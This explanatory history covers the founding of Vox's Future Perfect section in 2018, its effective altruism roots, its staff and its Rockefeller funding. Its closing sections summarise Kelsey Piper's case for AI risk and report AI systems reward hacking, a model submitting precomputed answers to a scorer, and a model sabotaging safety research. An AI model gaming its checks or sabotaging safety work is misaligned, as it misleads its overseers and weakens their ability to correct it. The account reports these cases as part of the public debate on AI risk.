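# The founding of Vox's Future Perfect section in 2018

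## Where the idea came from: Vox, effective altruism and the question of what news should cover

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. It opened on 15 October 2018 with start-up money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Its purpose was to report on problems that its founders thought were very important and badly under-covered, such as extreme poverty, factory farming and threats to human survival. Its writers look for those problems partly through effective altruism, a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

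### Vox and effective altruism

Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matt Yglesias founded Vox in 2014. The site specializes in explanatory journalism, which gives readers the background they need to follow a story as well as the latest developments. Most of its revenue came from advertising.

Vox's founders started from a complaint that news lacked context. In the January 2014 announcement, which Outside the Beltway's *Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias to Launch New Venture* reprinted in part, Klein wrote that new information is "perhaps not even usually" the most important information for understanding a topic. A focus on the new had made sense in print, where space was short, and Klein wanted to know why the internet had not fixed it. The complaint implied that Vox should better explain subjects like the Senate, but it left open whether those were the right subjects to cover.

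Effective altruists start from that second kind of question. They ask which problems a person could work on to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Dylan Matthews, who later founded Future Perfect with Klein, gave an example in a 2013 Washington Post article, *Join Wall Street. Save the world*. He wrote that a donation against malaria can save a life, while a cheque to the New York City Ballet probably cannot. He was describing the reasoning of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends giving opportunities by estimated cost-effectiveness. Comparisons like this have led the movement to focus on a few broad problems, which its members call cause areas. The main ones are global health and poverty, the welfare of farm animals, and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Existential risk includes the risks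 from pandemics and advanced AI.

### Klein and Matthews

Klein ran Wonkblog, a public policy blog at the Washington Post, and Matthews reported for it. In January 2014, Klein left for Vox Media, Vox's parent company. Matthews went too, and was one of Vox's first three employees, according to the charity The Life You Can Save. The charity shares its name with a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, which Matthews came across when he was young and which strengthened his interest in global health and poverty.

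By 2018 Klein no longer ran the newsroom. CNNMoney's *Lauren Williams named editor in chief of Vox* (2017) reported in September 2017 that he was handing the top job to Williams, his deputy, and becoming editor-at-large. He still held that title when Axios' *Ezra Klein and Lauren Williams are leaving Vox* (2020) announced his departure. An interviewer in 2021 introduced him as Vox's former "executive director", which seems to be a slip. Klein told CNNMoney that he wanted to work directly on the projects planned for 2018. The article mentions a daily podcast and a push into television, but nothing resembling Future Perfect.

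Matthews's interest in effective altruism is better documented. In April 2013 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed him about policy advocacy. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Dylan Matthews on 04/10/13* (2013), they discussed which political issues are important from a humanitarian perspective, which is close to the question Future Perfect would use to choose its coverage five years later. Soon afterwards, Matthews's *Join Wall Street* profiled Jason Trigg, who had gone into finance to give more money to effective charities. The article started enough of an argument that GiveWell joined in with *Our take on "earning to give"*.

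Matthews continued to pursue his interest in effective altruism at Vox. In August 2016, surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital removed his left kidney for donation to a stranger in Cincinnati. The donation started a chain of four transplants, as Longreads noted when it recommended his account of it. For *A genetically modified organism could end malaria and save millions of lives*, he interviewed the biologist Kevin Esvelt about gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. On launch day, Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) pointed to both pieces as forerunners of the new section. Matthews did not accept all of the movement's ideas, and he had doubted its worry about AI.

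In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, Matthews (2022) recalled that his years as a politics reporter were filled with Senate committee schedules, think tank reports and polling averages, and that people's attention never settled on the issues that mattered most to the most people. He wrote that effective altruism persuaded him there was more to the world than his niche in Washington, and that this discovery inspired him to co-found Future Perfect.

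### The malaria argument

Matthews and Klein had been arguing about this since their time at the Post. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, repeated Matthews's account in *Future Perfect*, an October 2019 conference talk. She said that when the two were covering minor points of Senate procedure, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important. Klein would answer that if they were covering what was really important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria."

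Matthews's gene-drive article puts malaria deaths in 2015 at between 438,000 and 720,000, or 1,200 to 2,000 a day, most of them children under five. An editor who ranked stories strictly by the harm at stake would run the same malaria story every day, because few Senate votes matter as much and the death toll barely changes from one day to the next.

Piper did not think Klein's joke was quite true, and there is good reason to agree with her. A reader may learn a great deal from the first article on malaria but almost nothing from the hundredth, so even an editor who cared only about doing good would eventually move on to other subjects. Still, the joke shows why "cover what matters" is not yet an editorial policy, since somebody has to decide how far to take it. Piper described Future Perfect as an attempt to go further than daily news does towards covering subjects like malaria.

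Piper's audience heard the anecdote secondhand, but Klein has since used the same example himself. When asked in 2021 how journalism decides what is important, he said that every day's front page could carry the number of people who had died of malaria.

### Why news stays with its old subjects

That remark comes from Klein's interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. The interview is the fullest account Klein has given of the thinking behind Future Perfect, but he gave it more than two years after the launch, when he had already left Vox for the New York Times, and to an audience that already liked the project.

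According to Klein, editors choose stories by a loose mix of criteria that no newsroom would publish as a framework. They roughly judge how important a story is and guess how much it will interest the audience. Social media has given that guess more weight. If everybody is talking about something, editors feel obliged to cover it on the homepage, however silly it is.

Controversy then distorts both judgements. Reporters cover disputes, and people mostly fight over things that are happening now, because organised interests have something to win or lose. People who will be alive in a century cannot start a dispute today. Klein thought others shared this weakness with journalists. He noted with some amusement that venture capitalists, technologists and clever economists were then putting their energy into arguing about whether Clubhouse, an audio chat app, was any good.

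He stressed path dependence most, meaning that a subject editors have treated as important in the past more easily gets coverage in the future. His example was tax. Fights over the tax code were at times central to how the American economy would perform, and institutions grew up around them. Congress has tax committees, think tanks employ specialists who write reports on tax, and lobbyists talk to members about it. All these people know journalists, who in turn know the subject. These institutions and relationships remain when the stakes shrink, so a newspaper can go on giving tax policy a great deal of space even when the question is whether the top rate should be 39.5% or 35.4%.

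Klein thought AI was more important than marginal changes in taxation over the next 10 or 15 years. Yet by his description, in 2021 no congressional committee dealt primarily with AI, hardly anyone in the executive branch had it as a distinct job, and the few think tanks looking at it were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. Reporters therefore had fewer hearings and reports to cover. Outlets also had plenty of people who had covered Congress for years and very few who had covered AI. Editors find it hard to move staff onto unfamiliar subjects, and publishers short of money are reluctant to risk it on a new beat.

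Wiblin suspected that readers were to blame. Klein disagreed, at least about AI. He thought the question of whether superintelligent computers will kill us was more gripping than much of what newspapers print, and that existential risk from AI got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next 20 years. He wanted ordinary, steady reporting on the technology, like the coverage Congress gets every day.

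Klein had some of this in mind before the launch. In Nieman Lab's *Ezra Klein hopes Vox can change the fact that…* (2017), an interview from the week of Donald Trump's inauguration, he said that news often privileges "the new over the important". He also hoped to pursue some less political subjects that he considered important and under-covered, once the new administration took up less of Vox's effort. He would not name them because he did not want to give away his ideas. His remark may well be an early trace of Future Perfect.

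Path dependence does not come up in the 2017 interview, though. Klein complained then that voters had heard all about Trump's tweets and next to nothing about his tax plan. By 2021, tax policy had become Klein's example of a subject with too much coverage. The two remarks are compatible, since a tax plan can matter more than a tweet and less than AI. But his point of comparison had changed, and it would be a mistake to assume that he already held the whole of the later theory in 2018.

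Tax reporters can also defend their coverage, because Congress votes on tax rates and a reader who learns about a bill in time can do something about it. Coverage of CRISPR gene editing or AI depends on a forecast of what will matter in 10 or 15 years, and Klein admitted that he had no simple way of making one. He didn't know whether to give his scarce attention to AI, CRISPR, lab-grown meat or antibiotic resistance. Path dependence explains why old subjects stay in the paper, but it doesn't help an editor choose new ones.

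### A second ranking

Klein told 80,000 Hours that politics has its ranking of priorities and effective altruists have another, which they more or less share although nobody has written it all down. He wanted newsrooms to explicitly use the effective altruists' ranking to guide some of their coverage, just as political journalists already use the political one. He said that as a columnist he would ask effective altruists what they thought was important, check whether he was covering it, and if he wasn't, ask whether he had a good excuse.

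None of this required him to agree fully with the ranking, and he did not. He thought the movement paid too much attention to what people can measure and gave false precision to things nobody can measure, citing the table in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the odds of various catastrophes. He used the phrase "mathematical blackmail" for arguments in which the future is so vast that the tiniest change in its prospects outweighs everything else. Still, a second ranking can be useful to an editor even if it is wrong in places, as long as its errors differ from those of the first. The editor can use it to find subjects that political reporters would have missed, and then judge each on its merits.

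A newsroom that adopts someone else's ranking of what matters may miss important subjects that are ranked too low. Klein remarked that effective altruists were less interested than he would have expected in how AI would affect jobs over the following 20 years. A section that chose its subjects based purely on their priorities could easily have missed that story.

### Readers and the bundle

Even a perfect ranking would not guarantee an audience. Wiblin argued that most people read the news because it interests or entertains them, so publishers who need readers have no particular reason to cover the world's most pressing problems. Klein agreed with much of this. He said that an outlet that rigorously covered only the most important stories in the world would end up with no readers.

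Klein answered that a newspaper is a bundle, in which popular sections such as style, culture and sports support the rest by bringing in money and readers. People who would never buy a paper devoted to local corruption buy one for the football and see the corruption story too. Officials know this, which is why the story has power over them. Klein therefore didn't want to abolish the entertaining sections. He objected to the priorities of the journalists who saw their own work as the important part.

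Klein seems to have planned Vox along these lines from the start. American Journalism Review's *Ezra Klein Promises 'Context' With New Publication* (2014) reported that the site would go beyond Wonkblog's policy news to "cultural topics and sports". Dean Starkman, who ran the business section of the Columbia Journalism Review, thought the plan sounded valuable but wondered whether it could be profitable.

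The sports-page comparison suits a printed paper better than a website. Someone who buys a newspaper has the front page in hand, but someone who opens a single Vox article in Apple News may never see what else Vox published that day. Klein told Wiblin that in many cases only about half of an article's readers were on the publisher's own site. Brendan Nyhan had raised the general problem in a February 2014 Columbia Journalism Review piece, *Putting the bundle back together?*, about how new kinds of outlet might replace the civic benefits of the newspaper. Online, popular articles can still help fund unpopular ones, but they are much less effective at bringing readers to them.

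Klein used to tell people at Vox that if something important is happening and the audience isn't interested, that is always the journalists' fault, not the audience's. Stories about animal suffering had done very well there, contrary to general expectation. But he conceded that it was hard to interest American readers in global development, because problems such as malaria affect people in other countries.

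For coverage like this, he favoured building what he called "institutions inside institutions". Such a section would have its own editor, writers and outside money, so its staff wouldn't have to worry much about traffic. It would be part of an outlet that already had an audience, lawyers and technical staff, which a new publication on the same subjects would have to find for itself.

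## What was launched on 15 October 2018: mission, staff and money

Future Perfect closely matched Klein's description of an institution inside an institution. It opened with a staff of six, a 14-month foundation grant and a place on an established outlet's website.

### The founding question

Matthews presented the section's mission to readers on launch day in *Future perfect, explained* (2018). Bryan Walsh repeated the question behind it seven years later in Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025): what would the staff write about if their only instruction was to cover "the most important stuff in the world", particularly what other outlets were not already covering widely?

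The second half of that question rules out many stories, including most about a presidential election, which is important but already gets more coverage than readers can use.

Effective altruists usually also ask whether anyone can do something about a problem. The founding question leaves this out, though Klein came close on launch day when he told podcast listeners that the section would focus on "evidence-based ways to make the world a better place".

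Matthews used two examples to explain the idea to Nieman Lab. He felt that news outlets treated animal welfare as a topic for animal rights supporters rather than a wider concern. His other example was the oil magnate John Paul Getty, who cared a lot about art but never asked where his money could do the most good. Matthews thought effective altruism was a good way to approach such questions.

### The first day

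Future Perfect published articles, a twice-weekly newsletter and a weekly podcast, which Matthews hosted. Nieman Lab picked out three pieces on the site that first day: an interview with Bill Gates, an article on epidemics and an analysis of ways out of extreme poverty.

Klein interviewed Gates for an hour in the Vox episode *Why Bill Gates is worried* (2018). They began with the Gates Foundation's warning, in its annual report, that progress against poverty and disease might stall because populations were growing fastest in the poorest places. Klein considered population growth the most fraught topic in philanthropy, given its history of bad predictions and cruel solutions. The Gateses treated it as both a poverty problem and an opportunity. Klein and Gates also discussed African development, whether economic growth brings political freedom, the risks of AI, and how to weigh future human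 lives against the present suffering of animals. During the episode, Klein directed listeners to the new section and its podcast.

Ron Klain, who had coordinated the White House response to Ebola in 2014–15, wrote the article on epidemics. In *A pandemic killing tens of millions of people is a real possibility*, Klain (2018) warned that the United States was not prepared for such a pandemic. He compared it to the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed more than 50 million people worldwide and as many as 675,000 in the United States, according to the passage quoted in ASCP's *Former Ebola Response Coordinator Says US Needs Better Plan For Mitigating Risk* (2018), a news summary from an American pathologists' society.

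In 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Klain was White House chief of staff, Klein told 80,000 Hours that some of the weaknesses the article dealt with had since become visible. The article is a good example of what the founders wanted, though one correct warning doesn't prove that the section chose its subjects well. Vox's readers could learn about pandemic preparedness more than a year before Covid-19 made it front-page news.

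The poverty piece covered research on how to help the very poorest people, conducted by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a non-profit that runs and promotes trials of anti-poverty programmes. According to IPA (2018), the article compared plain cash with "graduation" programmes, which usually combine an asset such as livestock with training, some cash support and regular coaching. It discussed results from Uganda and a large randomised trial across Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Cash is a useful benchmark because it is simple to hand out, so donors might as well give cash unless a more complicated programme does more good with the same money.

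None of these three pieces was mainly about animals, even though animal welfare was Matthews's first example of a neglected subject. Two had conventional news pegs: Klein's discussed a recent report, and Klain's was tied to a centenary. Future Perfect could ignore the day's controversies, but its writers still needed to give readers a reason to read about a subject now.

### The staff

Matthews and Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, led the section. Matthews was its lead writer and gave up his politics beat to work on it full-time. The other writers were Abby Higgins and Kelsey Piper. Byrd Pinkerton produced the podcast, and Sammy Fries, the engagement manager, coordinated the newsletter.

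Nieman Lab did not list Klein among the staff. Piper described him as Matthews's boss, and his known contributions to the launch were his work on the funding and the Gates interview.

Of the new hires, Piper has the best-documented background. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, she studied symbolic systems at Stanford and founded the effective altruism group there. As a student she also joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. She then led the writing team at Triplebyte, a company that screened and recruited staff for technology firms, and for many years she wrote the blog The Unit of Caring. In mid-2018 she heard rumours of the new section at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was telling people about it. She joined Vox that September.

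Piper was worried about the pace. About a week before she started, somebody pointed out that one Vox writer had published six articles in the previous week. She told a conference in 2019 that they spent about an hour checking how much all of Vox's writers had published, and that she was relieved to find most had written three or four articles.

Future Perfect's own pace was slightly slower because its writers had to learn about more subjects, but it was still fast. Piper described a typical day in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). On most days she sent her editor about three ideas, and he chose one or two. She then contacted experts, did the research and tried to file a draft before going home. She and her editor also finished editing the previous day's article.

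The original team soon changed. When Piper recorded that interview in early 2019, she and Matthews were the section's only writers. Sigal Samuel was about to join them from The Atlantic, and Vox was hiring a community manager.

### The Rockefeller grant

The Rockefeller Foundation awarded Vox Media $380,100 on 19 April 2018, according to the foundation's grant archive. Nieman Lab reported that the money would last 14 months, which comes to about $27,000 a month.

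Piper said the money paid for a few new writers, Matthews's move from politics, a social media manager and an editor. It probably didn't cover the whole cost of the section. Split evenly among the six launch-day staff, it would have come to about $4,500 each a month, with nothing left for benefits, travel or podcast production. Klein said Vox's advertising revenue also helped support Future Perfect.

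The foundation described the project differently from the founders. In its archive, it gives the purpose as a new digital section on "the policies, people and ideas that drive the modern altruist community". Matt Herrick, a Rockefeller spokesman, told Nieman Lab that lifting as many people as possible out of poverty would take big, bold ideas, and that new people and organisations with wealth were stepping forward to bet on them. He said Vox would explore the social impact of their efforts, which the foundation considered in the public interest.

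Herrick described a section about philanthropists and their projects, but Matthews and Klein wanted to report on the problems themselves. A section that fit Herrick's description would have had no obvious reason to publish Klain on pandemic preparedness. The podcast's second season, about how donors shape the movements they fund, was much closer to that description.

Rockefeller does not seem to have insisted on its own description. Piper told Wiblin that the foundation gave "very little" editorial direction and just wanted to make room for coverage of important issues outside the news cycle. She joined Vox months after the award, so she probably knew the foundation's wishes only secondhand, but she was well placed to notice whether anyone was telling her what to write.

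The grant also meant that Future Perfect did not need a certain number of page views to survive, although many departments at Vox had page-view targets. Vox kept the advertising revenue from the section's articles, which Piper called a bonus for the main business. She added that page views were still "pretty important", since writers want people to read their work.

Piper thought the project was a stretch for Rockefeller, which did not renew the grant. The foundation's other awards that year support her view. They include $500,000 towards a sustainable development centre in Southeast Asia and $100,000 for work on Africa's free trade agreement.

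### Who started it

Piper and Klein tell the story of the grant a little differently. In her 2019 talk, Piper said Matthews had told people at the San Francisco conference that Vox had just received money from Rockefeller to step back from the news cycle. When Matthews and Klein heard about the opportunity, she said, they "jumped on it". Her account makes it sound as if the money came first and the two men then found a use for it. In 2021, Klein described a more active role for himself, saying he had "worked with The Rockefeller Foundation to get the seed funding".

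Klein is the better witness on this point because he took part in the discussions, and Piper did not yet work at Vox. But he was describing his own achievement three years later, to an audience that admired it. The grant archive helps a little, because the grant's stated purpose already mentions a new section about altruism. Vox and Rockefeller had therefore probably agreed on the broad subject by the time of the award, so it is unlikely that Vox received money for a general experiment and only afterwards thought of effective altruism.

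The archive doesn't establish who approached whom. Both accounts could be true if somebody at Vox learned that Rockefeller was open to a proposal and Klein then developed one with the foundation.

### Why a team inside Vox

Foundations had paid for journalism before, often by sponsoring a series. Klein gave the hypothetical example of a foundation paying The Atlantic for 15 articles on the racial wealth gap over a year. Wiblin said that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, had recently funded a series on factory farming, which he thought was in The Guardian.

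Klein approved of such partnerships, since they pay for reporting that might not otherwise happen, but he saw more value in a permanent team. The journalists on a sponsored series may have four other things to do, and they write about its subject partly because the partnership requires it. Writers with a dedicated section and their own editor can commit themselves to the subject and show that it works. He thought this would cost little by the standards of foundations, though a lot for a newsroom.

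Piper saw some advantages in a new publication, which could also have had a dedicated team. It could have assumed that readers already knew about effective altruism and gone into more depth, whereas Vox wanted every article to make sense to a smart reader with no background. She still thought Future Perfect was lucky to be at Vox, where people came for coverage of Trump or *Game of Thrones* and colleagues already knew how to do journalism. The science and health team and the team that covered global warming both contributed articles. Piper said that she and Matthews lacked that expertise and could not have done something like Future Perfect without the rest of Vox.

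Klein also hoped that other outlets would copy the section. He thought editors would change their priorities in response to competition, not because somebody told them that their life's work was "garbage". Outside money would start a new kind of coverage, and if it succeeded, Vox and its rivals would eventually pay for it themselves. His precedent was reporting on poverty and inequality. Foundations still fund some of it, but many economics reporters now cover poverty as an ordinary part of their job.

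Under this plan, once Vox pays for everything, it has a reason to prefer subjects that bring in readers, which is the pressure the outside money was meant to relieve. Piper said that without grants Vox would have kept the writers, but that they would probably have shifted towards popular topics such as AI and plant-based meat and written fewer of the stories that did poorly. Klein's plan to move from foundation money to advertising might therefore work well for some of Future Perfect's subjects but badly for those that most needed the grant.

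Outside funding is risky because the funder may expect to influence the articles. Klein said donors have to accept a wall between the money and the coverage. For instance, a foundation might pay for reporting on AI, and the writer might conclude that the risk has been exaggerated. In his view that "can and should happen", because the foundation is paying for journalism, not advertisements.

### Independence from effective altruism

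Future Perfect also needed some distance from effective altruism, the movement that inspired it, which Piper said was one reason for its name. Neither Vox nor the movement wanted to call it "Effective Altruism Vox", but their reasons differed. She thought effective altruists did not want a news site to represent them to people who had never met one, especially if it got things wrong. Vox wanted a journalistic project and did not want to promise that each article was the one that would do the most good.

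She explained the difference by comparing Future Perfect to sports journalism. Just as sports reporters assume their readers care about sports and want to know what is going on, Future Perfect's writers assumed their readers cared about the most important questions in the world, and tried to give some answers. They were not producing a trade publication for effective altruists. Piper had told Wiblin earlier that year that Future Perfect was "not an effective altruist outlet", and that it would also cover subjects that fitted its mission but were not priorities for the movement.

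The same reasoning applied to money. Piper said the section would probably not accept funding directly from Open Philanthropy or from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. Such funding might make readers doubt that the writers were free to say what they liked, and the writers might come to feel less free. Rockefeller was a convenient first funder in this respect because it was not particularly oriented towards effective altruism.

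The personal ties were much closer. In early 2019 Piper called Matthews and Klein "very sympathetic" to effective altruism, and by October she was describing both of them, and herself, as effective altruists. She had taken the job because she thought it was one of the best ways she could improve the world. She found many of her stories on the EA Forum and asked effective altruists to email her if an article seemed likely to do harm.

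The sports comparison doesn't quite cover Piper's case. A football reporter may love football, but readers would want to know if the reporter had founded one club's supporters' association, and Piper had done something similar at Stanford. She argued that the section's independence would let it hold the movement to account if necessary. She said Future Perfect would send donors to GiveWell for as long as GiveWell seemed the best place to send them, and would cover it in detail if GiveWell's staff turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts.

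People associated Future Perfect with effective altruism despite its name. Nieman Lab called it "Vox's new section on effective altruism" in its launch-day headline, and a year later Piper conceded that many people still associated it with the movement. She thought Future Perfect might be the only place some of its readers had come across effective altruism.

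## How AI risk entered the coverage, from the launch to early 2019

AI had only a small place in Future Perfect when it opened. The podcast's trailer, *Introducing Future Perfect*, promised episodes on how to save lives, reform prisons, fight global warming and end world poverty. Nieman Lab's launch-day report did not mention AI. Klein and Gates discussed it as one subject among several, and the day's main article on a threat to humanity, by Klain, was about pandemics. A later description of the podcast listed controlling dangerous new technology instead of fighting global warming.

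At the launch, Piper already planned to cover AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe because they do not do what their makers intend. She told effective altruists that some people in their own movement still didn't really understand the case for worrying about it. She thought a clear and accurate explanation would be valuable. Matthews, by contrast, had published a widely shared article three years earlier complaining that effective altruists were becoming obsessed with AI.

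### Matthews's doubts

Matthews spent the first weekend of August 2015 at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, and described it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He admired much of what the effective altruism movement had done, including GiveWell's work and the early attention to factory farming, but he worried about its direction. It had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty but was increasingly about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Most of the movement's members were white men, many of them in the technology industry, and he suspected they had persuaded one another that the world most needed people like them.

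He also attacked an argument he kept hearing there, that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is enormously valuable because so many people could live in the future. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had estimated that there could be 10⁵² of them if humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains on computers. On that estimate, a donation that cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ saves 10³⁵ lives on average, far more than any malaria programme could.

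Matthews objected that people were making these probabilities up. In a passage that Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes, he imagined giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. The gift might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by so much less that it would save about a ten-trillionth of a life and be a waste of money. He didn't believe anyone understood the risks well enough to tell which.

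Matthews added that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. In an excerpt reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a wizard demands $10 for a spell that will save humanity from extinction. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but if enough future lives are at stake, paying him still has the higher expected value. Bostrom calls this problem Pascal's Mugging. Matthews thought it was a serious problem for anyone who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction "to the exclusion of anything else", which is a narrower criticism than one of AI safety research as a whole.

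Matthews gave less space to AI itself, about a paragraph according to Ryan Carey's reply, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He wondered whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a computer dominate people, whether AI systems might stay mere tools, and what it would mean for a machine to be friendly. He also feared that AI safety research might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

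### The replies to Matthews

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, put Matthews's smaller probability at 10⁻⁶⁶ and argued that nobody should ever use such a number. He calculated that an event with that probability was about ten times less likely than a researcher winning the lottery twice and then being caught by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in one particular second, while a presidential election ended in a tie. His point was that even made-up probabilities have to be believable, and that it is hard to find a believable one small enough to defeat Bostrom's argument.

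Carey said that people who are deeply unsure whether AI is dangerous should move their estimate towards 50%, not towards zero. He and Alexander denied that AI safety depended on Pascal's Mugging. Carey pointed out that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented the problem as an unsolved puzzle, and that MIRI had years earlier rejected it as a reason to act.

These replies deal well with the most extreme number, but they don't address the doubt about whether a donation would make a difference. Someone can think there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous and still have no idea whether $1,000 would change anything. A commenter made much the same point under Carey's article, and added that Matthews had never attributed the argument to MIRI but had reported what people at the conference told him. The commenter had also been there and heard the same argument.

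Alexander also disputed the claim that AI was taking over the movement. In Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), he cited a survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Global poverty was their top concern and AI risk came fifth out of ten, even though websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise the survey. By his count, only one of about thirty conference sessions was explicitly about AI, though he had not attended the conference. The survey also covered only one year, so it could not confirm or refute the trend Matthews was describing.

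Robert Wiblin answered the remark about computer scientists that December, in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*. He wrote that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers than computer scientists. He was studying genetics and economics when he became worried.

### The article of December 2018

Piper began her coverage of AI risk with Elon Musk, the most famous person worried about it. *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, published on 2 November 2018, said that the risk was not just a weird worry of his. She explained the risk in full in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, published on 21 December.

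Piper usually published about four articles a week, but she told Wiblin and Harris that she had several weeks to write this one and then spent several more revising it. Her editor started by writing down about ten questions that would occur to a smart person who had heard that effective altruists worry about AI but knew nothing else about it, such as whether AI could really get that smart, what it would do, and whether people could just turn it off. Piper said the list made her job much easier, because the questions were reasonable and she could set about answering them. The published article had nine questions and ran to more than 5,000 words.

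Piper opened with warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking, then moved on to the people at Oxford, Berkeley and elsewhere who had studied the problem. They worried that careless use of advanced AI could permanently cut humanity off from a good future. She also introduced the sceptics early. Some thought advanced AI was too distant to be worth thinking about yet, and others feared that hype about its power would kill their field. She thought people often talked past each other because they used "AI" to mean many different things.

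She particularly wanted to answer readers who saw AI risk as Silicon Valley's fantasy about its own importance, a view close to what Matthews had written in 2015. She replied that computer scientists had been raising the concern since the early days of computing and that many of the people working on it were at universities. In polls, people in Silicon Valley were less worried about AI than the general public.

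Wiblin thought critics could dismiss anyone who worried about AI, by calling experts self-interested and the public uninformed. Carey had made the same complaint three years earlier. Both were right that a person's job is poor evidence against what they believe. But the polls also don't help Piper's case much, since many people in Silicon Valley know little about AI.

### How small failures could become large ones

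Piper began her central argument with things AI systems already did. In reinforcement learning, engineers give a system a numerical reward, and it learns by trial and error to do whatever raises the number. If they reward a game-playing system for its score, it may find a bug that raises the score without good play. It will then exploit the bug, because the reward depends only on the score.

Such results are funny in a game, but Piper found them troubling when a system was predicting which prisoners should get parole and its predictions led to racial disparities that broke American law. She then asked what would happen if systems like these were much more powerful and controlled much more. Some researchers thought that engineers might build advanced AI with existing techniques. If so, the new systems would fail in the same known ways, and the failures would do more harm as the systems took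 on more important work. Because engineers could not yet reliably prevent the small failures, she thought it made sense to start working on the problem now.

The systems in her two examples go wrong in different ways. A game-playing system that hacks its score has found an unwanted way to earn its reward. A parole system usually learns from past records and can repeat the prejudices in them without exploiting any loophole. In both cases, the designers specified one thing and wanted another. This shows that the problem is common, but a fix for one system may not help the other.

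The argument also needs another step to show a threat to humanity. People can notice that parole software is biased and stop using it. A more powerful system that failed in the same way could do much more damage before anybody noticed, but the damage would be permanent only if people couldn't correct it in time. The argument therefore depends heavily on the answer to the editor's question about turning the AI off.

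The argument had the advantage of connecting AI risk to a debate that readers already knew. People often treated algorithmic bias and the difficulty of seeing how an algorithm reaches its decisions as competing with AI risk for public attention, but Piper came to see them all as part of the same problem. She did not include the common fear that self-driving cars would run somebody over. She thought it would be misleading to use that fear to win support for AI safety, because it was a different sort of problem.

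More recent research supports her claim that these failures would persist in more capable systems. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write fast code, found the answer the scoring program had already computed and submitted that instead. In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research, without being trained to do so. These cases don't settle whether people would lose the ability to correct such failures.

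### Without a sudden jump

Many earlier arguments for AI risk relied on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, perhaps by improving itself. People would then have no chance to learn from early mistakes. The prediction is complicated and disputed, and a reader who rejects it may conclude there is nothing to worry about.

Piper thought a hard takeoff was quite likely, but she did not want the case for safety work to depend on one. Her argument also works if AI improves gradually, as long as people keep giving more responsibility to systems they can't fully control. The case is somewhat weaker in that scenario because people would have more warning. Wiblin had become less convinced of a hard takeoff, and thought this affected how people should work on the problem more than whether they should.

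*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long analysis, also makes the case for AI risk with less emphasis than some earlier work on an extremely rapid rise in ability. It cites Piper's article among other discussions of the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

Matthews was one of the readers Piper persuaded. Wiblin said Matthews had tweeted that he used to be somewhat sceptical that AI posed a threat and had changed his mind. According to Piper, Matthews found the argument about scaling up failures new and compelling. She gave the article only part of the credit, because he already thought that many problems deserve some resources and only needed a clearer idea of what the worry was and why money would be useful now. She suspected that they had never disagreed as much as his public scepticism implied.

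Her account fits what Matthews wrote in 2015, when he objected to people who used vast numbers of future lives to justify putting AI ahead of everything else. Piper's argument did not depend on those numbers, and she was asking for only some resources, so Matthews could accept it without taking back what he had said about Pascal's Mugging. It also addressed one of his doubts about the technology, since a system doesn't have to be a scheming superintelligence to do something its makers never wanted. It did much less to address his complaint about who was in the movement and how they treated people with other priorities.

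### Whether publicity helps

Wiblin raised a risk that Piper had also considered, which was that journalists who convince people AI will be immensely powerful may lead companies and governments to hurry to build it first. He added that Vox was a very small part of that discussion. Piper said she tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible". She avoided describing it as the technology that would end death and colonise the galaxy, partly because she did not feel confident making such predictions. Instead, she stressed that AI built carelessly would benefit nobody, including its developers.

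That is a sensible way to discourage a race, because there is no advantage in being first to build something that fails, but it works only if readers believe the warning. A government that thinks its engineers will be more careful than its rival's may remember only that the technology is powerful.

Some effective altruists worried more generally that their ideas would lose too much when writers simplified them. The Centre for Effective Altruism had argued for media such as long podcasts, where people can explore an idea in depth. Piper's argument is easy to oversimplify. A reader could take it as a story about careless companies and miss the harder point that careful engineers didn't know how to prevent these failures either. She agreed that a single 2,000-word article rarely changes how anyone understands a complicated idea, but she hoped it would interest some readers enough to look for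 more.

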